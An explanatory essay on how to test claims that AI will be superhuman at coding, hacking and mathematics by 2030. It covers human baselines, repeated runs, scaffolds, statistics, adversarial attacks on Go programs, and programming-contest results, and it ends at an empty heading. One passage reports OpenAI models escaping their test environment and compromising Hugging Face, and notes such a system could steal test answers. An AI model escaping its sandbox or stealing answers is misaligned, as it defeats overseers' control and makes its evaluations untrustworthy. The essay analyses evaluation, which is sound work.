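# Superhuman AI at coding, hacking and mathematics by 2030: what results would establish the claim

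## What does it mean to call AI superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics?

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than any person can. Chess programs have been superhuman for about two decades. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, are newer and harder to judge, because they learn from huge collections of text and code instead of mastering a single game, and people disagree about how to compare them with human experts. The comparison is easier in coding, hacking (finding weaknesses in computer systems and breaking in through them) and mathematics, because a computer can often check the answer. It can test whether a program works, confirm whether an attack got in, and check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

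### The 2023 forecast

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, posted on 7 June 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described GPT2030, a hypothetical system with the abilities one could project for large language models in 2030. Steinhardt predicted that it "will likely be superhuman at various specific tasks, including coding, hacking, and math". This was a median guess, and Steinhardt allowed that it might be wrong.

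People tend to forecast AI by starting from the best current system and adding whatever improvement feels reasonable. Steinhardt thought this habit underestimates progress in a fast-moving field. The alternative was to measure how quickly scores had been rising, extrapolate the trend, and then consider what might speed it up or slow it down.

Steinhardt could extrapolate from several results in coding. OpenAI's GPT-4 had beaten a strong human baseline on puzzles from the practice site LeetCode, and the puzzles were published after its training cutoff, so it was unlikely to have memorised them. In the harder contests on the site Codeforces, DeepMind's AlphaCode was level with the median competitor. On APPS, a still harder set of problems, Parsel had scored 25.5% against AlphaCode's 7.8%. Forecasters expected a score of 80% around 2027, which Steinhardt placed above all but the very best humans.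 In mathematics, Google's Minerva had reached 50% on a set of competition problems called MATH, better than most human competitors, after a rise of more than 30 points in a year. Steinhardt also saw easy improvements that nobody had yet made, such as reducing arithmetic errors.

Steinhardt made the case for hacking in two sentences. He expected hacking to improve along with coding, and thought that models could search large codebases for flaws more thoroughly than people do. He also noted that people had already used ChatGPT to write attack code, including malware that keeps changing its own form. He gave no score, rate of improvement or human comparison, so he never really applied the post's own method to hacking. The post makes a better argument in a later discussion of misuse, where it says that an attacker can easily tell whether an attack worked, and that a model could practise on open-source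 software and learn from the results. That is a good reason to expect fast progress, but it doesn't show how good the best human hackers are.

The headline claim is also stronger than some of the detailed predictions. Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be "better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems", and proposed testing this against the median member of one university's mathematics faculty. A system could comfortably meet that prediction and still be worse than the leading mathematicians in every branch.

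### Better than whom?

In the strict sense, a superhuman system is better than the best human experts at a stated kind of task under stated conditions. The lowest bar people sometimes use is the median professional. The best individual is a much higher bar, the best team is usually higher still, and the highest is the combined achievement of everyone in the field, including every problem any of them has solved.

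Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google DeepMind, express bars of this sort as percentiles in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one (formerly "Virtuoso") the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. They rate breadth separately from depth, so a system can be superhuman at one narrow thing. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess engine Stockfish. Steinhardt's forecast is of that narrow kind and does not require a machine that is better than people at everything.

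A percentile means little without a stated comparison group. Morris and colleagues use "skilled adults", meaning adults who have the skill at all, so they would judge a system's English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. A system better than most professional mathematicians could be only Competent when compared with them, three levels below Superhuman, but it would probably reach Expert or higher if the group were everyone who can write a proof, including students. Some frameworks use even less skilled groups. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the well-educated adult. These groups are sensible for measuring general intelligence, but comparing a machine with them can't show whether it hacks better than the best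 hackers.

The top level avoids this problem, because the best person alive is also the best in any group that includes them. But someone has to find that person and persuade them to take the test. Burnell and colleagues also point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, which makes one top performer's result on a single occasion an unreliable benchmark.

Whether an AI counts as superhuman can depend on which people it is compared with, as a 2025 competition at MIT shows. The research group Epoch AI held it to measure how well people do on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions with known answers. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty strong undergraduates and subject specialists formed eight teams and had four and a half hours for 23 questions, with internet access but no generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five questions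 (22%), which beat the average team's 19% but was one fewer than the best team's six (26%). Together, the teams solved 35% of the questions, including all five that o4-mini solved.

So the same 22% is above the average team's score, just below the best team's, and well below the teams' combined score. The combined score may overstate human ability, because it gives people up to eight tries at a question where the model had one. It may also understate what mathematicians can do, because the participants were good local mathematicians and no team had a specialist in all four of the advanced topics.

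Other writers set the bar far above the best individual. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because better tools make people more capable, which would keep raising the human standard. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead requires superintelligence to exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Both definitions apply across virtually all cognitive tasks. Steinhardt's forecast requires only that AI be better than the best humans, with a lead that would survive a second round of testing.

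### Better at what?

Whoever claims that an AI is superhuman usually also chooses the tasks used to test it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a performance result is only as general as the set of tasks it is based on.

Contest tasks come with a precise statement, a time limit and a way to score the answer. Professional work often lacks all three. A software engineer has to work out what the customer wants, fit new code into old code that nobody fully understands, and take responsibility for the result a year later. Steinhardt accounts for this difference in his predictions. GPT2030 would run machine-learning experiments and write them up by itself, but graduate students and scientists would still give direction and judge the results, and the system might work for only several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or steering. Later definitions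 differ on which parts of the job the AI must do. The "superhuman coder" of AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* carries out experiments far faster than a company's best engineer but need not choose them, while the AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder" can replace an AI project's entire coding staff.

Proving well-posed theorems is a smaller part of a mathematician's job than it may seem from outside. For example, someone has to formulate a theorem before anyone can prove it. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a post addressed to mathematicians, Hilton imagines AI that is vastly more capable than people at every mathematical task, including building theories and explaining mathematics to humans as well as proving theorems.

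When an AI system proves a theorem that nobody could prove, or finds a flaw that every previous reader of the code missed, there is no human score to compare it with. The result can only be compared with earlier failures on the same problem. Sometimes many experts have tried hard to solve it, and sometimes only a few people have tried before losing interest. One such result also doesn't establish how well the system would do on everyday work.

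"AI" is also ambiguous. GPT2030 was to be one system with all of these skills, but today different systems lead in different skills. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a combined index of mathematics benchmarks in September 2026, but it scored 164 on the matching index for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. To judge what AI can do, it seems fair to take the best system in each field. Steinhardt's prediction, taken literally, requires a single system that outperforms people in all of them.

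### Once, or every time?

Burnell and colleagues warn that a language model can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps, so its best recorded performance may be far from what a user can count on. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled more than 120 runs by various models on that benchmark. By Epoch AI's count, 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one run. No user could have obtained that score by asking once, because nobody knew beforehand which model would solve which problem on which try.

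How much reliability matters depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. If a proof checker can pick out the one good proof in a hundred, the other ninety-nine waste only test-time compute, the computation a system uses to solve a problem rather than to train. Failed hacking attempts likewise waste only computation if the attacker can see whether each one worked. But the worst faults in a program for a hospital's records may stay hidden for months, so a system that writes an excellent program one time in a hundred is no help there.

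Many systems also include a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, runs many attempts and selects among them. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its components and because testing the model alone reveals little about what people will actually use. They acknowledge that the intelligence credited to the model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The whole system still seems the right unit here, because a cyberattack does the same damage however much of the work the scaffold did. The humans it is compared with should then have the same tools, as Burnell and colleagues also say.

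Human help is harder to allow in a claim that AI is superhuman. If a mathematician chooses the problem, suggests the method and discards the bad drafts, the result belongs to a team that includes a mathematician. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool through consultant and collaborator to fully autonomous agent. A result produced with AI as a collaborator can be excellent without showing whether the AI would have reached it alone.

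### The kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are cheap to run and make systems easy to compare, but they become less useful over time. The answers may leak into training data (contamination), or the best systems may all score near the maximum, so the test no longer separates them (saturation). Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic recipe as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours, and calls it obsolete because models have caught up with it.

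A live contest replaces the fixed set with fresh problems, so nobody can have trained on the answers, and it already attracts strong human competitors who are trying to win. But a contest may have only a handful of problems, so a single lucky or unlucky one can reorder the top places. Programmers, mathematicians and hackers all compete this way. In the hackers' version, capture the flag (CTF), teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems and retrieve secret strings of text, the "flags", to prove they got in.

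A CTF challenge often has a single, self-contained target. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attacker has to get through one machine to reach the next, and testers record how far the attack gets. Attacking a range is more like a real intrusion, though its builders decided how well to defend it.

In September 2026 Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 significant problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them, and they come with formal statements in Lean. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Because nobody had solved these problems, the human score starts at zero and there is no need to measure a baseline, but it is still necessary to judge how hard people had tried to solve them.

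### Why 2030 is a deadline

A claim that AI will do something by 2030 comes true when AI first does it, so results from before 2030 can establish it. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that AI solved hundreds of important mathematics problems in October 2026 and has found software vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades. If a result like these is good enough to establish the claim in one field, the claim is already true in that field. A loss to the best people in December 2026 would show only that the claim is not true yet, because about three years remain.

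Measuring early has some advantage, because it is still possible to arrange a contest between AI and unaided mathematicians. By 2030, the organisers may have trouble finding leading mathematicians who still work unaided. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

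## What makes a comparison between AI and the best humans fair and conclusive?

Chess is the best-known precedent. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, a year after Kasparov had won their first match 4–2. Kasparov suspected that a strong human player had helped the machine in the second game, and asked for the computer's logs. He also objected that IBM's team could study his games while he had seen almost none of Deep Blue's. IBM later published logs but declined another match and retired the machine.

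Even without these complaints, the match was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. It won two games, lost one and drew three, and a player equal to Kasparov would win at least two of three decisive games half the time. Later results were much more convincing. In 2005 the program Hydra scored 5½ out of 6 against Michael Adams, one of the ten best players in the world, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2.

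The same thing happened in Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016. An equally strong player would have a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games. Within about a year, a newer version had won 60 fast online games against leading professionals without a loss and beaten the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0, which left no serious doubt that AI was stronger than the best humans.

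In both games, people became sure that machines were better than the best humans because the machines kept winning. Tests of coding, hacking and mathematics can go wrong in the same ways as the Deep Blue match, and in several others.

### Fresh problems and equal time

The problems in a mathematics test have to be new to the model, because it may have seen the solutions to old ones in training. The organisers must therefore write the problems after training ends or keep them secret. This is less of a concern in chess, where almost every game reaches a new position. Training on old contest problems is fair, because human contestants do it too.

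The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will begin with models that interpret images, so it will provide little evidence about coding, hacking or mathematics for a while. PYMNTS also mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. A system that can do that might be able to steal the answers to a test. If it stole the answers to a mathematics test, that would be an impressive hacking result, but its score would not be evidence of mathematical ability.

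Both sides also need the same amount of time and the same number of submissions. In a programming contest, the judge tells entrants whether each submission passed. A program with unlimited submissions could therefore keep guessing until one passed, and its score would partly depend on how many attempts the organisers allowed. Equal time limits don't fully equalise the two sides, because a developer can run a thousand copies of a model in the hour given to one person. The developer must therefore also report how much computation was used.

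*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, gave human experts the same computing budget and wall-clock time as the AI systems. The experts also had the same model, Opus 4.8, to write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The two sides therefore differed mainly in the skill being tested.

### Tools, human help and cost

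The scaffold around a model can affect its score more than the model's own settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. It still scored 96.7% in the second scaffold with its reasoning effort set to "none".

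Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% with the standard scaffold. The like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Many people instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%.

OpenAI had already argued that the standard scaffold understates what its models can do. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI's complaint seems reasonable. People who use Astra can use those features too, so 99.9% is probably the better guide to what it can do. But anyone who quotes the figure has to say which scaffold produced it.

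A comparison with people also depends on which people were tested and what tools they had. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that baseline was the median number of actions taken by ordinary members of the public who had completed the level. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third scaffold that let it write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

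Human help is hard to see from outside, as Kasparov found when he played Deep Blue. A developer should state who chose the problem, who wrote the prompts, whether anyone intervened during the run, and who picked the final answer. Complete logs would let others check that account.

The declaration should also include cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 spent on the 62.7% run. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. A system that beats the best people at great expense has still beaten them, but the expense affects which people are the right comparison. If one answer costs as much as employing five experts for a year, the developer should compare the system with five experts working for a year.

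### Announcing the attempt and reporting every run

A developer who enters a contest in secret can also keep a defeat secret. Suppose a programming final has 12 human finalists, and an AI exactly as good as each of them also enters. Its chance of coming first is 1 in 13, or about 8%. If its developer secretly enters it in ten such finals, the chance of at least one win is 1 − (12/13)^10, or about 55%. The developer could then announce one victory over twelve of the best programmers in the world without disclosing the other nine finals.

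Announcing the entry beforehand solves this. If the AI were only as good as the finalists, it would win two announced contests in a row once in 169 times, or 0.6%. The announcement should name the exact system, because otherwise the developer could enter several versions and report only the best one.

The same selection can happen inside a single test, when a developer runs a model many times and publishes the highest score. Readers can correct for this only if they know the number of runs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires developers to say which versions of a model they tested and whether any was identical to the released one. This rule could also apply to tests in other fields. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard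 and found that many details were included inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Independent grading

Nobody has to judge who won a chess game, and a computer can check some results in coding, hacking and mathematics. But somebody still has to specify what the computer checks. A faulty program can pass every hidden test if the tests are too easy, and a formally verified proof may establish a slightly different theorem from the one intended.

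When people grade the answers, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for the number of graders, their qualifications, how far they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. Many developers instead use a model as the grader because it is cheaper, but researchers have found that automated graders can recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously. A developer that uses its own models both to answer and to grade should therefore check a sample of the marks against those of human experts.

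The answer key can also be wrong. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, for years the standard test of general knowledge for language models, contain errors. A system that gives correct answers therefore cannot score much above 93%.

### Finding the best people and getting them to try

Many published human baselines are very weak evidence of how well experts perform. *VISTA* (2026), a study of AI systems that play games, describes who set three of these baselines. For the GameWorld benchmark, two graduate students in computer science attempted all 170 tasks, one as the "novice" and the other, after some practice, as the "expert". For AI GameStore, 106 people recruited online had two minutes per game. For ARC-AGI-3, 486 members of the public took part, with ten people trying each game.

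Burnell and colleagues advise giving people the same instructions, worked examples and answer format as the AI. This applies to experts too, since a brilliant mathematician can lose marks by misunderstanding an unfamiliar answer format.

*TasteVal* comes much closer to an expert baseline. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, who had recently worked at places such as Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. It paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt's score became the human baseline.

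Even so, a small sample is unlikely to include the very best people. If we picked 24 members of a profession at random, the chance of including anyone from its top 1% would be 1 − 0.99^24, or 21%. With two people it would be 2%. Recruiters don't pick at random, so the real chances are higher, but an AI that beats the better of two good researchers may still be worse than the best researcher in the field.

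Long tasks make recruitment even harder. The research group METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many good programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Some benchmark builders instead guess how long a person would take. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, requires AI to rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. One of its developers thinks a task AI has completed would take an experienced engineer several weeks, but calls this estimate extremely speculative because nobody has timed a person doing it.

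Established contests avoid most of these difficulties because their qualifying rounds have already selected the strongest people, and finalists who have trained for years have more reason to try hard than paid testers do.

### How much can a few results show?

Suppose every condition holds, and an AI and a champion meet on ten problems. The AI does better on six. Its true success rate against the champion could be quite different from 60%, because ten problems are a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this kind of uncertainty, is

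(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With six successes in ten it runs from 31% to 83%. The AI may be much better than the champion or clearly worse. Sixty successes in a hundred would give an interval from just over 50% to 69%, which would only just establish that the AI is ahead.

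A perfect score also leaves some doubt about how often a system fails. If it fails on a fraction q of all problems of some kind, it solves 41 out of 41 with probability (1 − q)^41, which is 5% when q is about 7%. So a system that solves all 41 could still fail on roughly one in fourteen problems of that kind. To lower this 7% limit to 1%, it would need a perfect score on about 300 problems.

Chess players describe differences in skill with Elo ratings, and several programming sites use similar systems. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

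E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under the Elo formula, equally rated players are each expected to score 50%, a player with a 200-point lead 76%, and one with a 400-point lead 91%. By the same formula, the AI's score of six out of ten against the champion is consistent with anything from a 137-point lead for the champion to a 278-point lead for the AI.

A large lead over each opponent doesn't guarantee first place in a big field. The Elo formula can be extended to the final with 12 equally rated people by making each entrant's chance of winning proportional to 10^(R/400), where R is the entrant's rating. An AI rated 200 points above everyone else would then win 21% of the time. With a 400-point lead, it would beat any one finalist in 91% of head-to-head matches but win the final only 45% of the time. Real contests won't follow this model exactly, but it shows why the result of one final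 is weak evidence for or against an AI.

All these calculations treat the problems as a random sample of some larger collection. A contest with five problems by the same author may be a poor sample of programming. Another report from NIST, on 22 language models and three popular benchmarks, uses statistical models to estimate how accurate a system would be on questions beyond those in a test, allowing for differences in difficulty.

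When a test has few hard tasks, one unusual task can change the result a lot. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

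### Success once and success every time

If a system solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers call this best-of-k scoring, or pass@k. A system with p = 0.3 fails on most tries but has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The probability of succeeding on all k tries is p^k, so even a system with p = 0.9 has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

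Real tests contain a mixture of problems, so a system's average score on one try doesn't determine what share it would solve at least once in several tries, or what share it would solve every time. For example, two systems could both score 50%, one by always solving the same half of the problems and the other by having an even chance on each. Over five tries, the first would solve 50% of the problems at least once and 50% every time. The second would solve about 97% at least once and about 3% every time.

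Headline scores sometimes count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which is more flattering than a single-attempt score. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a result for GPT-6 Astra of 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does. If the attempts were independent, Astra's average on a single attempt could be anywhere from 70% to 99.2%. Unless Astra can identify which of its four answers is right, it relies on the grader to pick it out.

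*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models answer easy questions. The benchmark has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on repeated tries.

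The study tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try and scored 100% on the families when given four tries. Under the strict rule, those five averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of the other models did far worse. Across all 18, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Answering each of four variants correctly four times takes sixteen correct answers in a row. A model that got 97% of answers right, with its mistakes falling at random, would manage this only 61% of the time. The leading models did considerably better, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% involved misjudging a position, direction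 or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and they kept only failures that would look absurd to a person. They tested models on single questions without tools, so the results don't show how consistently a model writes programs or proves theorems. But they do show that a model can score very high on one try and still often fail on a group of questions.

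People would not get a perfect score either if they had to succeed on every try. In the 2006 match against Deep Fritz, Kramnik, the world champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move. If a test requires an AI to succeed ten times in a row, its organisers should find out how often the best humans can do the same.

### What if an opponent looks for the weakness?

Go is the most striking example of a superhuman system having a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. There was already good evidence that such programs were superhuman, since ELF OpenGo, an older and weaker one, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

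Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position to see how it would play, but could not see the network's weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo specifically, not to copy it.

The first adversary made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This trick worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked it with a simple rule and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the stones.

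The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at a setting well above the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Yet the adversary was so bad at Go that it lost to human amateurs.

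One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs, who lose to professionals, beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't describe these results because they give each player a single number, which ranks the players in one order, and no order fits.

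KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and got its win rate back up to 47% at the earlier above-human setting. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

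- **More training on the trick.** A version of KataGo from December 2023, with over twice as much of this training, lost 65% of games to a new adversary that used a variant of the ring. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at a lower but still superhuman setting.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program could beat nearly every adversary it had trained against. A fresh adversary, with less than 5% of the program's training computation, won 81% of games.
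- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a design unlike KataGo's. The ring trick beat that as well.

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched many positions. But these programs never fully learned to handle ring-shaped groups, even though a human beginner can learn to defend against attacks on them.

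KataGo is clearly superhuman at ordinary Go against professionals who haven't studied the trick for beating it, but not against an expert who has. A claim of superhuman skill needn't cover the worst case, but it must state whether opponents could prepare. Human champions spend months studying each other's games, and Kasparov's complaint in 1997 was largely that he couldn't study Deep Blue's. Human players also change their approach after losing twice in the same way, whereas Wang and colleagues attacked a fixed program that didn't learn between games.

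Tseng and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, that nobody should be able to make the system commit a losing blunder that a human would not. This seems too demanding as a definition of superhuman, but it is a good requirement for a system that has to face attackers.

An AI's worst-case performance matters least in mathematics, because no opponent is looking for its weaknesses and a correct proof remains correct even if the same system fails at a simple task such as counting coffee mugs. Contest programming is similar, as long as the organisers don't choose problems to exploit one entrant. In hacking, the worst case matters more for defence than for attack. An attacker can fail many times and still succeed, but an AI that defends a network faces people who can buy a copy of it and practise until they find a weakness like the ring of stones that defeated Go programs.

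## Has AI beaten the best competitive programmers?

Competitive programmers write programs to solve precisely stated problems in timed contests, and a computer marks each program by running it on hidden tests. For example, a program might have two seconds to find the cheapest way to connect a million towns by road. The obvious method usually gives the right answer but takes far too long, so most of the skill lies in finding a faster one.

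Between September 2025 and August 2026, AI systems from three developers scored higher than every human entrant in five contests. The contests differed a lot in which humans competed and how scoring worked.

### The scoring rules

Secondary-school students compete individually in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). On each of two days, they have five hours to solve three problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has several subtasks, which are easier versions with smaller inputs or extra assumptions, and a program earns points for each subtask it solves. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) explains that a contestant's score for a problem is the sum of their best results on each subtask, even across different submissions, so several partly correct programs can together earn full marks. About one contestant in twelve receives a gold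 medal.

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. A team gets credit for a problem only if its program passes every hidden test, and the team that solves the most problems wins. Judges break ties by adding up the minutes each team took to solve its problems, plus 20 for every wrong submission on a problem it eventually solved. The lowest total wins.

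AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites about a dozen of the world's best programmers to Tokyo each year for its World Tour Finals. Contestants don't have to be students, and there are two divisions. The algorithm division requires exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems. In the heuristic division, everyone works on one open-ended problem, such as planning delivery routes, for which nobody can compute the best possible answer. Programs are scored on how good their answers are. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, contestants must wait at least five minutes between submissions, and the ranking during the contest is only provisional. Afterwards AtCoder runs each contestant's last program on new inputs, so nobody can win by tuning a program to the inputs used for the provisional scores.

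Codeforces runs frequent online contests and gives each regular competitor an Elo-style rating. AI developers often quote a Codeforces rating for a model, but they usually estimate it from where the model would have placed in old contests. OpenAI put its o3 model at 2,724 in early 2025, when the top human ratings were near 4,000. Under the Elo formula, o3 would have beaten a player at that level less than once in a thousand contests. These estimates help track progress, but they depend on the developer's choices about submissions and time, so a live contest is better evidence.

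### What happened in 2025

An OpenAI model narrowly lost the AtCoder heuristic final in July 2025. It led for most of the ten hours before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model, a lead of 9.5%. The model finished ahead of the other 11 people. The news site The Decoder reports that it ran without human help and that OpenAI, which sponsored the event, didn't reveal which model it was. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division.

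At the IOI a few weeks later, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, the system had the same five-hour sessions and 50-submission limit as the contestants, and it combined general-purpose models with no custom training for the IOI. The year before, OpenAI's system placed around the middle of the field and just missed a bronze medal.

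AI first clearly beat every human entrant at the ICPC World Finals in Baku on 4 September 2025. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The results archive CPHOF records that the best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system had the same PDF and the same five hours as the students, and that an official ICPC judge assessed its programs. Willison reports that GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the hardest one. The system could run code but had no internet access.

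The experimental model solved that last problem on its ninth submission. Under ICPC rules, eight wrong submissions add 160 penalty minutes, but penalties only separate teams that solve the same number of problems. The penalty could have decided the winner if a human team had also solved all 12, but none did.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems at the same contest. Google DeepMind (2025) calculates that its total time of 677 minutes would have put it second, ahead of two university teams that also solved 10. Gemini solved one problem that no university team did. Together, the university teams solved the other 11, one fewer than OpenAI's system.

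This was strong evidence about students, but many of the best competitive programmers are too old for the ICPC. The three people on a team also have to share one keyboard, a handicap that a group of models doesn't have.

### A win for $1,300

Some of the evidence from heuristic contests comes from Sakana AI, a Tokyo company. It built ALE-Bench, a benchmark of optimisation problems whose best answers are too hard to compute, and ALE-Agent, an agent that works on them. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 21st among about 1,000 people in a live AtCoder heuristic contest in May 2025. The agent later came first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 people.

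The agent used several leading models, and Sakana AI puts the cost of computation at $1,300. That is a lot for one programming contest, but about what a company might pay a good engineer for a day or two. So at least one of these wins did not need computing on the scale of a data centre.

This first place is weaker evidence than a World Tour Final result in other ways. Anyone can enter AtCoder's regular contests, so the field includes many ordinary competitors and only the top ones who chose to enter that day. The agent had also entered at least one earlier contest without winning, although finishing first out of 805 is unlikely to be luck alone.

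### AtCoder's 2026 finals

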